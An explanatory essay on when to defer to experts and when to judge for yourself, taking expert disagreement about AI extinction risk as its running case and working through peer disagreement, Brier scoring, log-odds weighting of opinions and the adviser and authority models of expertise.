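# Deferring to experts or judging for yourself: the case of AI extinction risk

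## The question and the terms it needs

People rely on experts for most of what they believe about medicine, economics or the climate, and philosophers have written a good deal about when they should. Deference means adopting another person's or group's view because they hold it, not because their arguments persuaded you. Advice to defer works best where experts broadly agree, but they disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Some researchers who know the technology well treat this as one of the gravest risks of the century, while others treat it as speculation. Anyone who wants an accurate view therefore has to decide whose judgement to rely on, and how far to rely on their own.

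One university student faced this problem while choosing a career. The student belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worry about AI. On the movement's public forum, the student asked whether a smart and truthseeking person can do better than defer on "Might AI lead to extinction?" when smarter and more careful people are available to defer to. The student knew one such person, who had also spent far longer than the student thinking about the question. But the student knew nobody who defers to the biggest and cleverest group on everything.

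What everybody does is weak evidence about accuracy, since everybody could be making the same mistake. The point about the cleverer friend is harder to answer, because the friend would presumably be better than you even at comparing the experts, which sounds like a humbler task than settling the question and one that an outsider could manage.

Someone in the student's position could follow any of three policies: adopt the view of the largest group of experts, adopt the view of the most capable group even if it is small, or weigh the arguments and records of all the groups and reach a conclusion that may match none of them.

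If you weigh the groups yourself, you still take other people's word for facts such as what an AI system did in a test, how many researchers answered a survey, or what a forecaster predicted ten years ago. One person who replied to the student admitted to having no arguments of their own for gravity or for the existence of stars. This policy differs from the other two in that you accept other people's facts but draw your own conclusion.

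A layperson can also decline to take a view. Worsnip's survey of the philosophical literature, *Deference to Experts*, reports Michael Huemer's argument for doing so. If the experts cannot agree, the question is probably very hard to answer on the available evidence, and a layperson is even less likely to get it right, so the layperson should suspend judgement. This is a good argument against confident opinions, but it is less help to someone who has to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes a doctor whose colleagues cannot say whether surgery or medication is better for a patient. She can suspend judgement about which is better, but if she does nothing she has in effect chosen against surgery. The student likewise either takes the job in AI safety or does not, and needs some probability to decide by.

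### Which group to defer to

The student guessed that effective altruists were the "largest and smartest" expert group on AI extinction. Several people who replied disagreed, one because the question draws on many disciplines and effective altruists are not better than other people at all of them. This person added that effective altruists may have deliberated longer, but their motives for doing so make them a biased sample. Another person answered that everyone else had thought about the question so much less that effective altruists were the top experts by default, even with their biases. A third replied that the same standard would make prophets of doom the experts on the end of the world.

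The most useful contribution was a comparison with cryptocurrency. People who work in crypto have thought about it more than almost anyone, yet few outsiders would adopt their opinion of it, because those who suspected it was worthless mostly never joined. The ideal group to defer to would be clever, honest people whom somebody had paid to study the subject hard whatever they thought of it at the start. No such group exists for AI extinction. The candidates that do exist are these:

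- Machine-learning researchers build and study the systems that learn from data, on which current AI rests.
- AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it.
- Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers selected for high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.
- Academic critics doubt the case for extinction risk or the numbers that people attach to it; among them are the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

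Machine-learning researchers are the largest group by headcount, but safety researchers have probably spent the most hours on extinction in particular. "Most capable" is even more ambiguous, because it can mean knowledge of AI, skill at forecasting or care in argument, and each meaning favours a different group. So somebody has to judge the groups before either policy of deference gives an answer, and that is part of the work that deference was supposed to save.

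Worsnip describes a general form of this difficulty. "Expert" can mean someone the public treats as an authority on a subject, or someone with a reliable record of being right about it. People with public authority are easy to find, but some of them are biased or badly informed. Those with a reliable record deserve deference, but to check that record you need an independent way of knowing the truth, and if you had that you would hardly need them. Worsnip tentatively suggests a compromise, which is to treat people as experts if they have the status and you lack strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. On AI extinction, machine-learning researchers and at least some of their critics meet this standard, and these people disagree with one another.

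### The terms, on one small example

The example comes from *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017). Adam and Beatrice are looking at a tree and disagree about whether it is an oak. Adam puts the probability at 0.8, and Beatrice puts it at 0.4.

Object-level reasons are evidence and arguments about the question itself, such as the shape of the leaves and the texture of the bark. Beatrice's estimate of 0.4 and her record of usually being right about trees are facts about who believes what and how far to trust them. Adam's 0.8 is his impression, the probability he reaches from the evidence and arguments before allowing for what others believe. If Beatrice has explained her reasons, his impression may take them into account, but not the mere fact that she is unconvinced. Suppose Adam then allows for her disagreement and lowers his probability to 0.6. This is his all-things-considered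 view, which also takes into account what others believe and how reliable they are.

Adam partly deferred when he moved from 0.8 to 0.6. If Beatrice had pointed out something about the leaves that changed his mind, he might have reached the same number through persuasion, without deferring. Lewis uses the same two figures and recommends that people report their impressions publicly, because anyone combining several opinions needs to know what each person thought before listening to the others.

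The EA Forum's *Independent impression*, a short reference entry, traces the distinction to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's. In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed a strict version, in which an impression rests only on evidence you have verified yourself. The economist Robin Hanson asked how that version would treat something you once looked up in an encyclopedia. Hardly anyone would have an impression of AI extinction risk in the strict sense, since hardly anyone has checked the experiments themselves. The looser definition is workable because it lets an impression rest on facts that other people report, provided that you set aside the conclusions they drew.

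Beatrice is Adam's epistemic peer if she is as likely as he is to be right about this tree, given her information and ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the factors that affect this likelihood: cognitive ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distractions, biases, attentiveness and intellectual virtues. Peers need not match on every factor, because an advantage on one can make up for a deficit on another. The quarrel over effective altruists was fundamentally about these factors. One side stressed time spent and the other stressed bias, and nobody has a way to weigh one against the other.

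The same article distinguishes two senses of "peer" that people often confuse: someone you think is as likely as you to be right, and someone you think is as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagree. Suppose Adam is looking at what he takes to be an obvious oak, with acorns on it. He thinks Beatrice is as likely as he is to identify it correctly, so he expects her to agree. If she then says it is a beech, he will conclude that she has made a mistake. She is his peer in the first sense but not the second. Now suppose two students have compared years of mathematics homework. On the problems where their answers differed, each was right 40% of the time, and both were wrong the remaining 20%. When they differ again, neither has any reason to favour their own answer. The homework record makes this case clear, but no comparable record exists for disagreements about AI extinction, so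 a person who infers from a disagreement that the other side has made a mistake has nothing to check that inference against.

Now suppose that Beatrice reasons as well as Adam, has seen everything he has, and also came back in the autumn to look for acorns. She is then a better-informed peer, meaning someone who reasons as well as you do and has all your evidence plus more. The student's friend is at least a better-informed peer. People disagree about how far Adam should move towards her view, or towards that of an ordinary peer. Lewis takes an extreme position called strong modesty, which holds that you should give your own impression no more weight than that of any one other peer.

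### What makes one probability better than another

"Better" here means more accurate. It is easy to check whether a yes-or-no answer was right, but a probability of 0.8 is neither right nor wrong about a single tree. Forecasting researchers use two main standards to judge the accuracy of probabilities.

A person is calibrated if, over many judgements, things happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, if Adam is calibrated, about 80% of the trees to which he gives a 0.8 probability of being an oak turn out to be oaks. Calibration alone is easy to achieve and can be worthless. If 30% of the trees in a wood are oaks, someone who says 0.3 about every tree is perfectly calibrated even if they cannot tell an oak from a birch. A good forecaster also needs to give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that do not, which Merkle and Hartman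 (2018) call discrimination in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*.

The Brier score combines the two. For each possible outcome, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the outcome occurred or 0 if it did not, square the result, and add up. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. If the tree is an oak:

Adam: (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08

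Beatrice: (0.4 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² = 0.72

Had it been something else, Adam would have scored 1.28 and Beatrice 0.32. (Many writers count only one of the two terms for a yes-or-no question. That halves every score, so their scale runs from 0 to 1.)

The score gives people a reason to report their real probability. If that probability is *p* and they announce *q*, their expected score is 2[*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²], which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. Announcing a higher number to sound alarmed, or a lower one to sound sensible, makes the expected score worse.

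In the standard breakdown, which Merkle and Hartman set out, the average score over many questions equals uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. In the wood with 30% oaks it is 0.42, which is also the score of someone who always says 0.3. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.50, and the extra 0.08 is miscalibration. A forecaster can score below 0.42 only with some ability to tell oaks from other trees.

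### Why nobody has a score on extinction

All of this needs many questions with known answers. One tree is very little evidence about Adam and Beatrice, because a perfectly calibrated person who says 0.8 is still on the wrong side one time in five. Human extinction is also a single event, and it is even less useful for judging forecasters. If it happens, nobody is left to score the forecasts. If the deadline passes and people are still here, the lowest forecast automatically gets the best score, whether the danger was always negligible or humanity was lucky.

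The natural substitute is a track record, meaning how often a person's or group's earlier checkable claims proved correct. Narayanan and Kapoor give three reasons why it will not settle the matter. First, skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to another. If someone with a good record on elections announced that aliens were about to land, that record would be no reason to believe them. Second, long-range forecasts take decades to check. Third, a habit of overstating the chance of rare events barely affects a forecaster's ordinary scores.

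They support this last point with a thought experiment about two forecasters. One always states the true probability. The other does the same except that she never goes below 1%, so she may overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. This figure depends heavily on their assumption that the two answer different questions, which lets luck outweigh the difference between them. If both answer the same questions, a rough calculation gives something like a hundred thousand. That is still far more than anyone has answered, so the conclusion stands. Understating a rare risk, by contrast, can bring a heavy penalty. Under the logarithmic score, another common measure, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives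 an infinite penalty.

Narayanan and Kapoor direct their argument at governments, which owe the public an explanation for costly policies, but it also applies to private judgement. No track record can show that the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk is reliable, or that yours is. Someone who rejects every group's estimate as guesswork but trusts their own impression is not applying the objection to their own guess.

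In *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, Dickens (2025) says he is happy to defer on most questions about the future. He reads the combined prediction on a forecasting site and more or less believes it. He would like to do the same for existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, but finds no combined forecast that looks reliable. He cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on long-range forecasters, and so no way to know whether people who are good at short-range questions are also good at long-range ones.

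The evidence on deferring versus judging for yourself therefore has to be indirect, and results from questions with known answers may not carry over to one whose answer is unknown. Philosophical and statistical arguments show which policy works better if certain assumptions about people and their errors hold. Laboratory experiments test whether people become more accurate when they take advice, or when they judge arguments for themselves. Forecasting tournaments compare domain experts, who have specialist knowledge of the subject, with superforecasters on questions that have since been resolved. Surveys record what the expert groups believe about AI extinction. They also provide the numbers for pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. Historical cases show how individuals fared when they went against expert opinion.

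## Why a better-informed person's overall view should outweigh your own

Lewis's argument for strong modesty begins with two equally good judges, Adam and Beatrice. They have argued about the tree until each knows everything the other has noticed, and they still disagree. Adam puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice puts it at 0.4. A third person, Oliver, knows nothing about trees. He knows only the two numbers and that Adam and Beatrice are epistemic peers. Lewis argues that Oliver should say 0.6, because he has no reason to favour either of them.

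Brier scores, where lower is better, support this. If the tree is an oak, Oliver scores 0.32, while Adam's and Beatrice's scores average 0.40. If it is not an oak, Oliver scores 0.72 and their average is 0.80. Oliver's score is therefore 0.08 better than their average whatever the tree turns out to be. One of them will always beat him, but he cannot tell in advance which. Over thousands of trees like this, he will do better by splitting the difference than by leaning towards either of them.

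Lewis then says that Adam should do exactly what Oliver does and say 0.6. People resist this step because Adam has seen the leaves and Oliver has not. But Beatrice has seen the same leaves, and Adam accepts that she reads them as well as he does. If he finds them persuasive and she does not, one of them is misreading them, and it is as likely to be Adam as Beatrice.

Lewis argues that Adam's 0.8 already summarizes everything he makes of the leaves and the bark, just as Beatrice's 0.4 summarizes what she makes of them, so Adam is not setting aside what he can see for himself, even if it seems that way. If he splits the difference and then raises the answer to 0.7 because the leaves look so much like oak leaves, he has counted the leaves twice.

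Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. You and a friend watch a long series of horse races and disagree about who won some of them. At the start you think that whenever you disagree, each of you is equally likely to be right, and you never learn the results. If you were nevertheless 70% confident in your own answer each time you disagreed, then after enough disagreements you would be almost certain that you had the better record, and so that you were the better judge. Yet you would have learned only that your friend often disagreed with you. Elga thinks this is absurd, and giving the two answers equal weight seems to be the only way to avoid it. The argument assumes that you considered your friend a peer to begin with, and Elga offers no general method for deciding who counts as one.

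If you have 99 peers who have each looked into a question independently, your own view should count for only one hundredth of the total, and Elga accepts this. Lewis compares averaging people's views to averaging repeated readings from a bad thermometer. The error of the average falls with the square root of the number of readings, so the average of ten people's views has about a third of the typical person's error. This holds only if people's errors are unrelated, which is hard to achieve in a large group.

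### When the other person knows more

The student and the cleverer friend are not peers. Lewis compares unequal cases like this to a sundial and an atomic clock. If you have read the atomic clock, the sundial gives you practically no further information about the time, so you would not average the two readings. He thinks a layperson is often like the sundial, and people who have spent years on a subject are like the atomic clock.

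Beatrice is better informed than Adam because she went back to look for acorns. Both are good reasoners, and she has already taken into account the leaves and bark that his impression is based on. Once Adam knows her probability, his own adds nothing to it.

Elga states complete deference as a rule about probabilities:

P(H | her credence is x) = x

"Credence" is the philosophers' word for a person's probability. Under the rule, if you suppose her probability for a claim H is x, yours should be x as well. Elga treats his local weather forecaster this way, so if she gives a 60% chance of rain, he does too.

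When he does this, he defers to her information, because she has everything he has and more, and to her judgement, meaning how she gets from information to opinions. Either can fail without the other. A forecaster who is drunk may have all the weather data, but you should not trust her conclusions. A sober forecaster may lack something that you know. In Elga's example, you have been secretly seeding the clouds. Suppose the forecaster doesn't know this and her probability of rain is 5%. Rather than copy that number, you should ask what her probability would be if she knew about the seeding. If the news would multiply her odds of rain by 20, for instance, your probability should be about 51%. Elga calls someone you treat this way a guru, and someone whose probability you simply adopt an expert.

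He also thinks that complete deference is rarely right. If the forecaster predicted that it would rain aubergines, you would conclude that something was wrong with the forecaster. You also cannot be certain that you are good at picking forecasters, so you should not completely trust even a perfect one.

For everyday cases he offers a more general rule. When you disagree with someone, you should think she is as likely to be right as you would have expected her to be in such a disagreement, leaving out your reasoning on the disputed question. If you would have expected the friend to be right in 80% of your disagreements about AI, you should be 80% confident that she is right when one comes up.

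The circumstances of the disagreement can change that figure. Suppose two people who are normally equally good at arithmetic split a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. The person who got $28 can reasonably think the other answer is so absurd that it is probably wrong. Many people react similarly to the idea that AI could kill everyone. But Elga adds that if your friend finds your answer just as absurd as you find hers, and each of you has sometimes been right in such disagreements, the odds are even again. People who worry about extinction often find a very low estimate of the risk absurd too, so the feeling of absurdity alone favours neither side.

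The rule is harder to apply when a dispute is part of a larger one. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. To rate Beth's judgement on abortion, Ann has to rely on her own opinions about these other matters, and by those opinions Beth is usually wrong. So Ann does not count her as a peer, and the rule does not require Ann to move halfway. Elga recognises that you would then defer most to people who already agree with you on related questions. This is uncomfortable for someone who cares about accuracy, because Beth can discount Ann in the same way and at least one of them is mistaken. The student is better placed because they judged the friend smarter and more careful on general grounds, not because of her opinion about AI.

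### Experts who doubt their own expertise

Elga's simple rule also breaks down when the expert is unsure that she is the expert. Suppose you want to defer to the best-informed person at a conference, whoever that is. That person is only 70% sure that she is the best informed, and thinks it might be someone else with different opinions. To apply the rule, you suppose that the best-informed person has exactly her opinions. Under that supposition you are certain of this claim, but she is still only 70% sure of it. The rule requires you to adopt her probability for every claim, and you cannot do so for this one.

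In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an expert like this modest, a use of the word unrelated to Lewis's. They describe a popular repair, due to the philosopher Ned Hall among others, under which you adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. This removes the contradiction, but they show that it also allows deference to people nobody should defer to. For example, you might give two possibilities 50% each, while the expert gives only 20% to whichever is true. If she learned that she was the expert, she could work out from her own opinions which possibility was true, and so could you, so you satisfy the repaired rule. But if you let her bet for you, she would lose every time.

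They propose instead that you defer to someone if, for any decision you might face, you would rather use her probabilities than your own. They prove that this is the same as expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. You can defer in this sense without copying her numbers. Suppose there are two possibilities, a and b, and you give each 50%. You know that the expert gives a 90% if a is true, and gives b 80% if b is true. If you learned that she gave a 90%, you could infer that a was true and go to 100%. Yet before learning her number, you would much rather have her place your bets than place them yourself.

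This makes deference easier to justify in the case of AI. An expert on AI extinction might well doubt that anybody, herself included, can estimate the risk. On this account, neither that doubt nor modest overconfidence disqualifies her, as long as you expect her estimate to be closer to the truth than yours. *Local Trust*, a later post that builds on the paper, describes Alice, a forecaster who is overconfident when she says 75%, and shows that you can still do better by letting her decide than by deciding for yourself.

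Dorst and colleagues also point out that most real deference is local. You defer to the weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Similarly, you could prefer a machine-learning researcher's probabilities to your own about what the next AI system will be able to do, but not about whether such systems will kill everyone.

### How much weight your own view keeps

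Most advisers are better than you in some respects but don't have both all your evidence and flawless judgement, so it helps to know how much weight your own view should keep. The calculation is easiest in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about −2.2 for a probability of 10% and 0 for a probability of 50%.

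Averaging probabilities also has the drawback that the result can depend on whether people average before or after learning new evidence. If Adam and Beatrice average to 0.6, and then both learn something that multiplies the odds of an oak by 4, they end up at 0.86. If they learn it first and average afterwards, they end up at 0.83. If they average their log-odds instead, the order makes no difference. Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, finds that the results of Elga's equal weight view also depend on the order.

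An error has to be measured from something. It cannot be the outcome, since a certainty has infinite log-odds. Lewis supplies a better target in what he calls the ideal observer, someone with all the relevant information and perfect judgement. Your error is then the distance between your log-odds and that observer's. Call the size of your typical error *s* and the size of hers *f* (strictly, these are standard deviations), and let *r* be the correlation between your errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If neither of you tends to err in a particular direction, the combination with the smallest expected squared error gives your view this weight and hers the rest:

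weight on your view = (f² − r·s·f) / (s² + f² − 2r·s·f)

Suppose her typical error is 1 and yours is 2. If the ideal observer would say 10%, she will usually say between about 4% and 23%, and you between about 1.5% and 45%. Now suppose your impression of the chance that AI causes human extinction is 50% and her estimate is 10%. (Both figures are invented.) The table shows what you should conclude.

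| Correlation between your errors | Weight on your view | Combined probability | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 15% | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 13% | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10% | 1.00 |

Even in the most favourable row, your estimate ends up close to hers. If you ignored your own view completely, your typical error would be 1.00, which is never much worse than the best you could do. Splitting the difference would give 25%, with a typical error of between 1.1 and 1.3 depending on the correlation, so it would be less accurate than copying her. If your errors are unrelated to hers, splitting the difference beats copying her only when your typical error is less than about 1.7 times hers.

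How much your view can add to a better-informed person's depends on how correlated your errors are. Her errors can come from mistakes in her reasoning or from lacking evidence that neither of you has seen. Yours can come from lacking that same evidence, from lacking evidence that only she has seen, and from your own mistakes in reasoning. If you are equally prone to such mistakes but make different ones, giving your view a little weight reduces the effect of her mistakes, but it can't supply the evidence you both lack.

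When the correlation in this example is 0, her error consists entirely of slips, so even a poor second opinion deserves some weight. When it is 0.5, she is the better-informed peer in the strictest sense: she makes no slips, and her error comes entirely from missing evidence. You lack that evidence too, and more besides, so your view cannot correct hers and is redundant. A real person with all your evidence and more will still slip now and then, so your view deserves a small weight if you slip on different things.

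Shared reading makes your opinion less likely to add something to your friend's, because people who learned a subject from the same books and blog posts tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose you read everything on her shelves, so that your typical error falls from 2 to 1.5 but the correlation between your errors and hers rises from 0 to 0.5. The weight on your view then falls from 0.2 to 0.14, because you have become more accurate mostly by becoming more like her. You would add more by reading what she has not read.

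At higher correlations, the weight on your own view becomes negative, which means you should move past her view and away from your own. This can make sense if you make the same mistakes as she does, but to a greater degree. In practice, nobody knows *s*, *f* and *r* well enough to act on this.

The weak point is the assumption that neither of you tends to err in a particular direction. Suppose that people with gloomy views are more likely to study AI risk, and that her estimates are therefore too high by 2 on the log-odds scale. Her typical error is then about 2.2, and your estimate is the better one. If you know the size of the bias, you can subtract it and go back to the formula. If you only suspect that one of two peers is biased, and cannot say which one or in which direction, Lewis argues that you have no better option than to treat them alike. The formula does not help in the hard cases,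 where you have some evidence of a bias but no measure of it.

### Which of her numbers to use

Someone who has thought about AI for years has both an impression of her own and an all-things-considered view, and the two may differ a lot. If you are going to adopt one person's number, you want her all-things-considered view, because it includes what she has learned from other people's opinions. She may also have already allowed for your view, or for the views of many people who think as you do. In that case even the small weights in the table are too high, because they count your opinion twice.

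If you are pooling several people's opinions, you need their impressions. Lewis gives an example in which Adam's impression is 0.8 and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 0.4, so the average is 0.53. But suppose Beatrice hears Adam's view first and moves to 0.6, while Adam stays at 0.8. Charlie now averages 0.8, 0.6 and his own 0.4, and gets 0.6. This is too high because he has counted Adam's impression one and a half times, once directly and half again through Beatrice's revised view.

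The problem grows as more people join in. Charlie now announces 0.6. A fourth person has an impression of 0.4 and averages it with the three published numbers. The result is again 0.6, though the four impressions average 0.5. Three of the four people thought the tree was probably not an oak, but you couldn't tell that from the numbers they announced. The average stays high because Adam spoke first and didn't take anyone else's view into account.

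This is why Lewis wants people to publish their impressions and keep their all-things-considered views for their own decisions. He thinks effective altruists do this badly, and that too many of them agree with a few admired figures. If he is right, a hundred effective altruists who report the same probability of extinction may be passing on the impressions of only a few people.

Keeping the two numbers apart also addresses the worry that deference is a kind of free-riding, since if everybody deferred, nobody would examine the evidence and soon no one's opinion would be worth deferring to. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who tries to reach his own conclusions about economic models independently of the consensus but thinks that, if he were made dictator, he should implement the consensus policy. The student could similarly work through the arguments about AI and tell people what they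 suggest, while still using the friend's number to choose a career.

### Experts as advisers

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey objects to the idea that an expert's word should replace your own reasons. She calls this the authority model and attributes it to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. On their account, when you recognise someone as an authority, you do not weigh what they say against your other evidence. You still have that evidence, but it no longer affects what you believe. Lackey thinks experts are advisers whose word is always evidence to weigh with the rest.

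The main argument for the authority model is about track records. Suppose that on a series of yes-or-no questions you are right 60% of the time and the authority is right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. If you always follow the authority, you are right 80% of the time. Now suppose you make up your own mind first and overrule the authority when you feel strongly enough. If you do this in a quarter of your disagreements, and the strength of your feelings is unrelated to who is right, your accuracy falls to 75%. The loss comes entirely from the cases where you overrule the authority. Raz concludes that you can match its accuracy only by deferring completely.

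Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which people do worse than rats. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about three times in four, as if they could tell when red was coming, which makes them right only about 62.5% of the time.

Lackey has three replies. First, defenders of the authority model, such as Zagzebski, let you reject an authority who says something outrageous. Zagzebski's example is a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. But you can recognise that advice as outrageous only by weighing it against what you already know about pills. Second, you could follow an expert every time without discarding your own reasons, by always giving her testimony enough weight to outweigh them. You would be right exactly as often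 as if you had discarded them. Third, always following the expert is less accurate than following her except when you know that she is wrong.

The first two replies seem right, and they fit the formula above, where giving your view zero weight is a result of weighing, not a refusal to weigh. The third is true but less useful than it looks. Making an exception improves your accuracy only if you are right more often than the expert in the cases where you make it. This is guaranteed when you know that she is wrong, but not when you merely find her advice "highly doubtful", which Lackey also allows as a ground for exceptions. Raz's argument applies again to the doubtful cases, since having some reason to disagree may not make you more accurate, and the people in the light experiment presumably felt that they had some reason to guess red.

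Lackey's case is stronger when the authority is a bad one. Someone raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge that the group's leaders are the best guide to the truth, and on the authority model nothing they later learn can count against what the leaders say. If they eventually lose faith in the leaders, they will have spent years ignoring the evidence they now need. Anyone asking about AI extinction also starts with authorities who contradict each other, and the model offers no way to choose between them, since choosing would mean weighing their views.

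Lackey also thinks advisers are easier to identify than authorities. You may be unable to tell which of two experts is more reliable, but you can tell which one explains the issues clearly, listens to your concerns and answers questions with an open mind. But these qualities help you reach accurate views only to the extent that experts who have them are more often right, and she gives no evidence that they are.

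Someone who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue may have no way to assess the answer. Lackey replies that they can still have evidence about the scientist's reliability, and she concedes that an expert's testimony can weigh so much that it virtually settles what you believe. In practice, then, a layperson following the adviser model will often believe exactly what they would under the authority model. But on Lackey's model you keep using your own evidence, and can change your mind if you find enough evidence against the expert's view.

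### Evidence that she lacks

All the arguments for giving your own view little or no weight are weaker if you know something that the better-informed person does not. Lewis repeats an example from the computer scientist Hal Finney. Someone tosses two coins out of sight. You learn only that the first came up heads, and another person learns only that the second did. Each of you gives a probability of one half that both are heads. But either of you would have said zero if your coin had come up tails, so once you hear each other's answers, you can both be certain that both coins are heads. Averaging your answers would have left you both at one half. The right answer can lie well outside the range of two people's opinions when each has evidence that the other lacks.

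The cloud-seeding example supports starting from the expert's probability in these cases and asking what it would become if she knew what you know. Lewis warns that people are bad at estimating this. Many who think they have found a new consideration are wrong, because the experts have already discussed it somewhere, think it too weak to mention, or can see that it is not relevant. He suggests assuming that an expert would move less than you guess, and then checking by telling her the consideration. He also proposes a bet in which you and a sceptic agree to pay an expert to read your argument, and you cover the fee if she does not change her mind.

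The student can do this for free because the expert is a friend. If the new argument changes the friend's probability estimate, the student should adjust their own in the same direction. If she has heard the argument before, which is quite likely given how long she has spent on the question, her estimate already takes it into account.

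## Whether your own reading of the arguments can justify departing from the experts

A student who reads machine-learning researchers on extinction may find some of their arguments poor. Under strong modesty, this should not affect how far the student trusts the researchers. John Halstead, a researcher in effective altruism, calls this the Object-level Reasons Restriction. Under this rule, you may not use your own impression of the arguments on a question to judge how reliable people are on it. You pick the experts beforehand by their ability, their numbers, the time they have spent and the scrutiny they have faced, and then accept their conclusion even if their reasons look bad to you. Halstead finds this rule in Lewis, who tells people to work out which experts are best placed to answer a question and believe whatever they agree on.

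In Halstead's counterexample, you think Geoff and Hilda are equally good judges of whether sleeping pills work. Geoff then defends his answer with homeopathy, the theory that diluting a substance makes it a stronger remedy. You should now trust him less than Hilda, but the rule forbids this. It would allow it if he had used the same theory about hay fever, because that would be evidence about his grasp of medicine in general. Halstead argues that if a homeopathic argument about hay fever counts against Geoff's reliability on sleeping pills, a homeopathic argument about sleeping pills must too.

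This seems to refute the rule as he states it. But one reader pointed out that Geoff is an easy case, since there is something close to an expert consensus against homeopathy. You can trust him less by deferring to other experts, without relying on your own reading. Cases are harder when your own reading is your only reason to think an argument is bad.

In those cases, how far your trust should fall depends on how often a good judge's argument would look bad to you. As an invented example, suppose you are 90% sure that Geoff is a good judge, and that 1% of good judges and 20% of bad ones would use homeopathy. If he uses it, you should be only 31% sure that he is a good judge. Now suppose he instead gives a statistical argument that looks wrong to you. You don't know much statistics, so 30% of the arguments you hear from good judges look wrong to you, compared with 50% of those from bad judges.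 You should still be 84% sure that he is a good judge. Someone new to AI who finds a researcher's argument unconvincing is usually in this second position.

Halstead doesn't think just anyone can do this well. One of his examples of someone who can is the economist David Roodman, who reviewed the research on how saving lives affects birth rates. Roodman ruled out comparisons between countries and some other studies because of their methods, and gave more weight to the rest. He still relied on other researchers' findings, but chose which ones by examining how they had reached them.

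### Whether this just favours your own beliefs

The obvious objection is that you have settled your disagreement with Geoff by trusting him less for disagreeing with you. Halstead replies, using a distinction from the philosopher David Enoch, that your reason for trusting Geoff less is that homeopathy is unscientific, not that you believe it is. If you held that belief but were wrong, you would not want to trust Geoff less, so the mere fact that you believe it is not your reason. In *Not just a truthometer* (2010), Enoch argues more generally that people cannot treat themselves as mere truthometers, devices with a certain probability of being right.

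The distinction answers the charge of vanity, but it doesn't make anyone more accurate. A homeopath can say just as sincerely that he distrusts doctors because homeopathy works, not because he believes it works. If you misunderstand a good argument, it can look exactly like a bad one to you.

Someone might also object that people do better if they never mark experts down in this way. Halstead answers that they would do better still by making an exception for people like Geoff. Lackey argued the same way against the authority model, and both arguments share a weakness, since exceptions only help if you can tell when to make them. In a reply to Halstead, Lewis recommends lowering your confidence in your own reasons, rather than your opinion of a peer, when the peer's case looks bad. He expects people who do the opposite to be much less accurate as a group. For example, mathematicians have proved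 that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. A crank who is sure that they are wrong can conclude that mathematicians are fools, and will then have no reason to listen when they explain his mistake.

### Whether the evidence still counts after a disagreement

The philosopher Thomas Kelly raises a different objection to deference between peers in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011). He accepts that two equally reliable thermometers deserve equal weight, so if yours reads 68 degrees and mine reads 72, neither of us should favour our own. But we have only the readings, whereas Adam and Beatrice can also examine the tree. On what Kelly calls the total evidence view, the right response depends on all their evidence, including the leaves and bark as well as each other's opinions. If the leaves and bark really do support 0.8, Adam has read them correctly and should give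 his own opinion extra weight. Cohen, in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, calls this an ingenious challenge, but still thinks that something close to equal weight must be right.

Kelly also doubts that a body of evidence always supports exactly one probability. If 0.7 and some slightly lower figure are both reasonable on the same evidence, he sees no need for the people who hold them to change their minds. He may be right about what is reasonable, but averaging can still improve accuracy. Oliver's average scored better than the mean of Adam's and Beatrice's scores, and that would be true even if both of their estimates were reasonable. The advantage is tiny when two estimates are close together. For 0.7 and 0.6 it is a sixteenth of what it was for 0.8 and 0.4.

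Kelly's view is also hard to apply. Adam should give his own reading extra weight if he has read the leaves correctly, but Beatrice is just as confident that she has. *More hope for conciliationism* explains that neither policy feels right because changing your mind seems to ignore the original evidence, while keeping your view seems to ignore the evidence that you may have made a mistake.

Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, defends the view that disagreement can require you to change your mind even if you read the evidence correctly the first time. He thinks you have to judge a peer's reliability independently of the dispute. To decide how far to trust Beatrice about this tree, Adam has to set aside the reasoning that led him to think it is an oak. Otherwise he could use his belief that it is an oak to conclude that Beatrice, who denies it, is bad at identifying trees.

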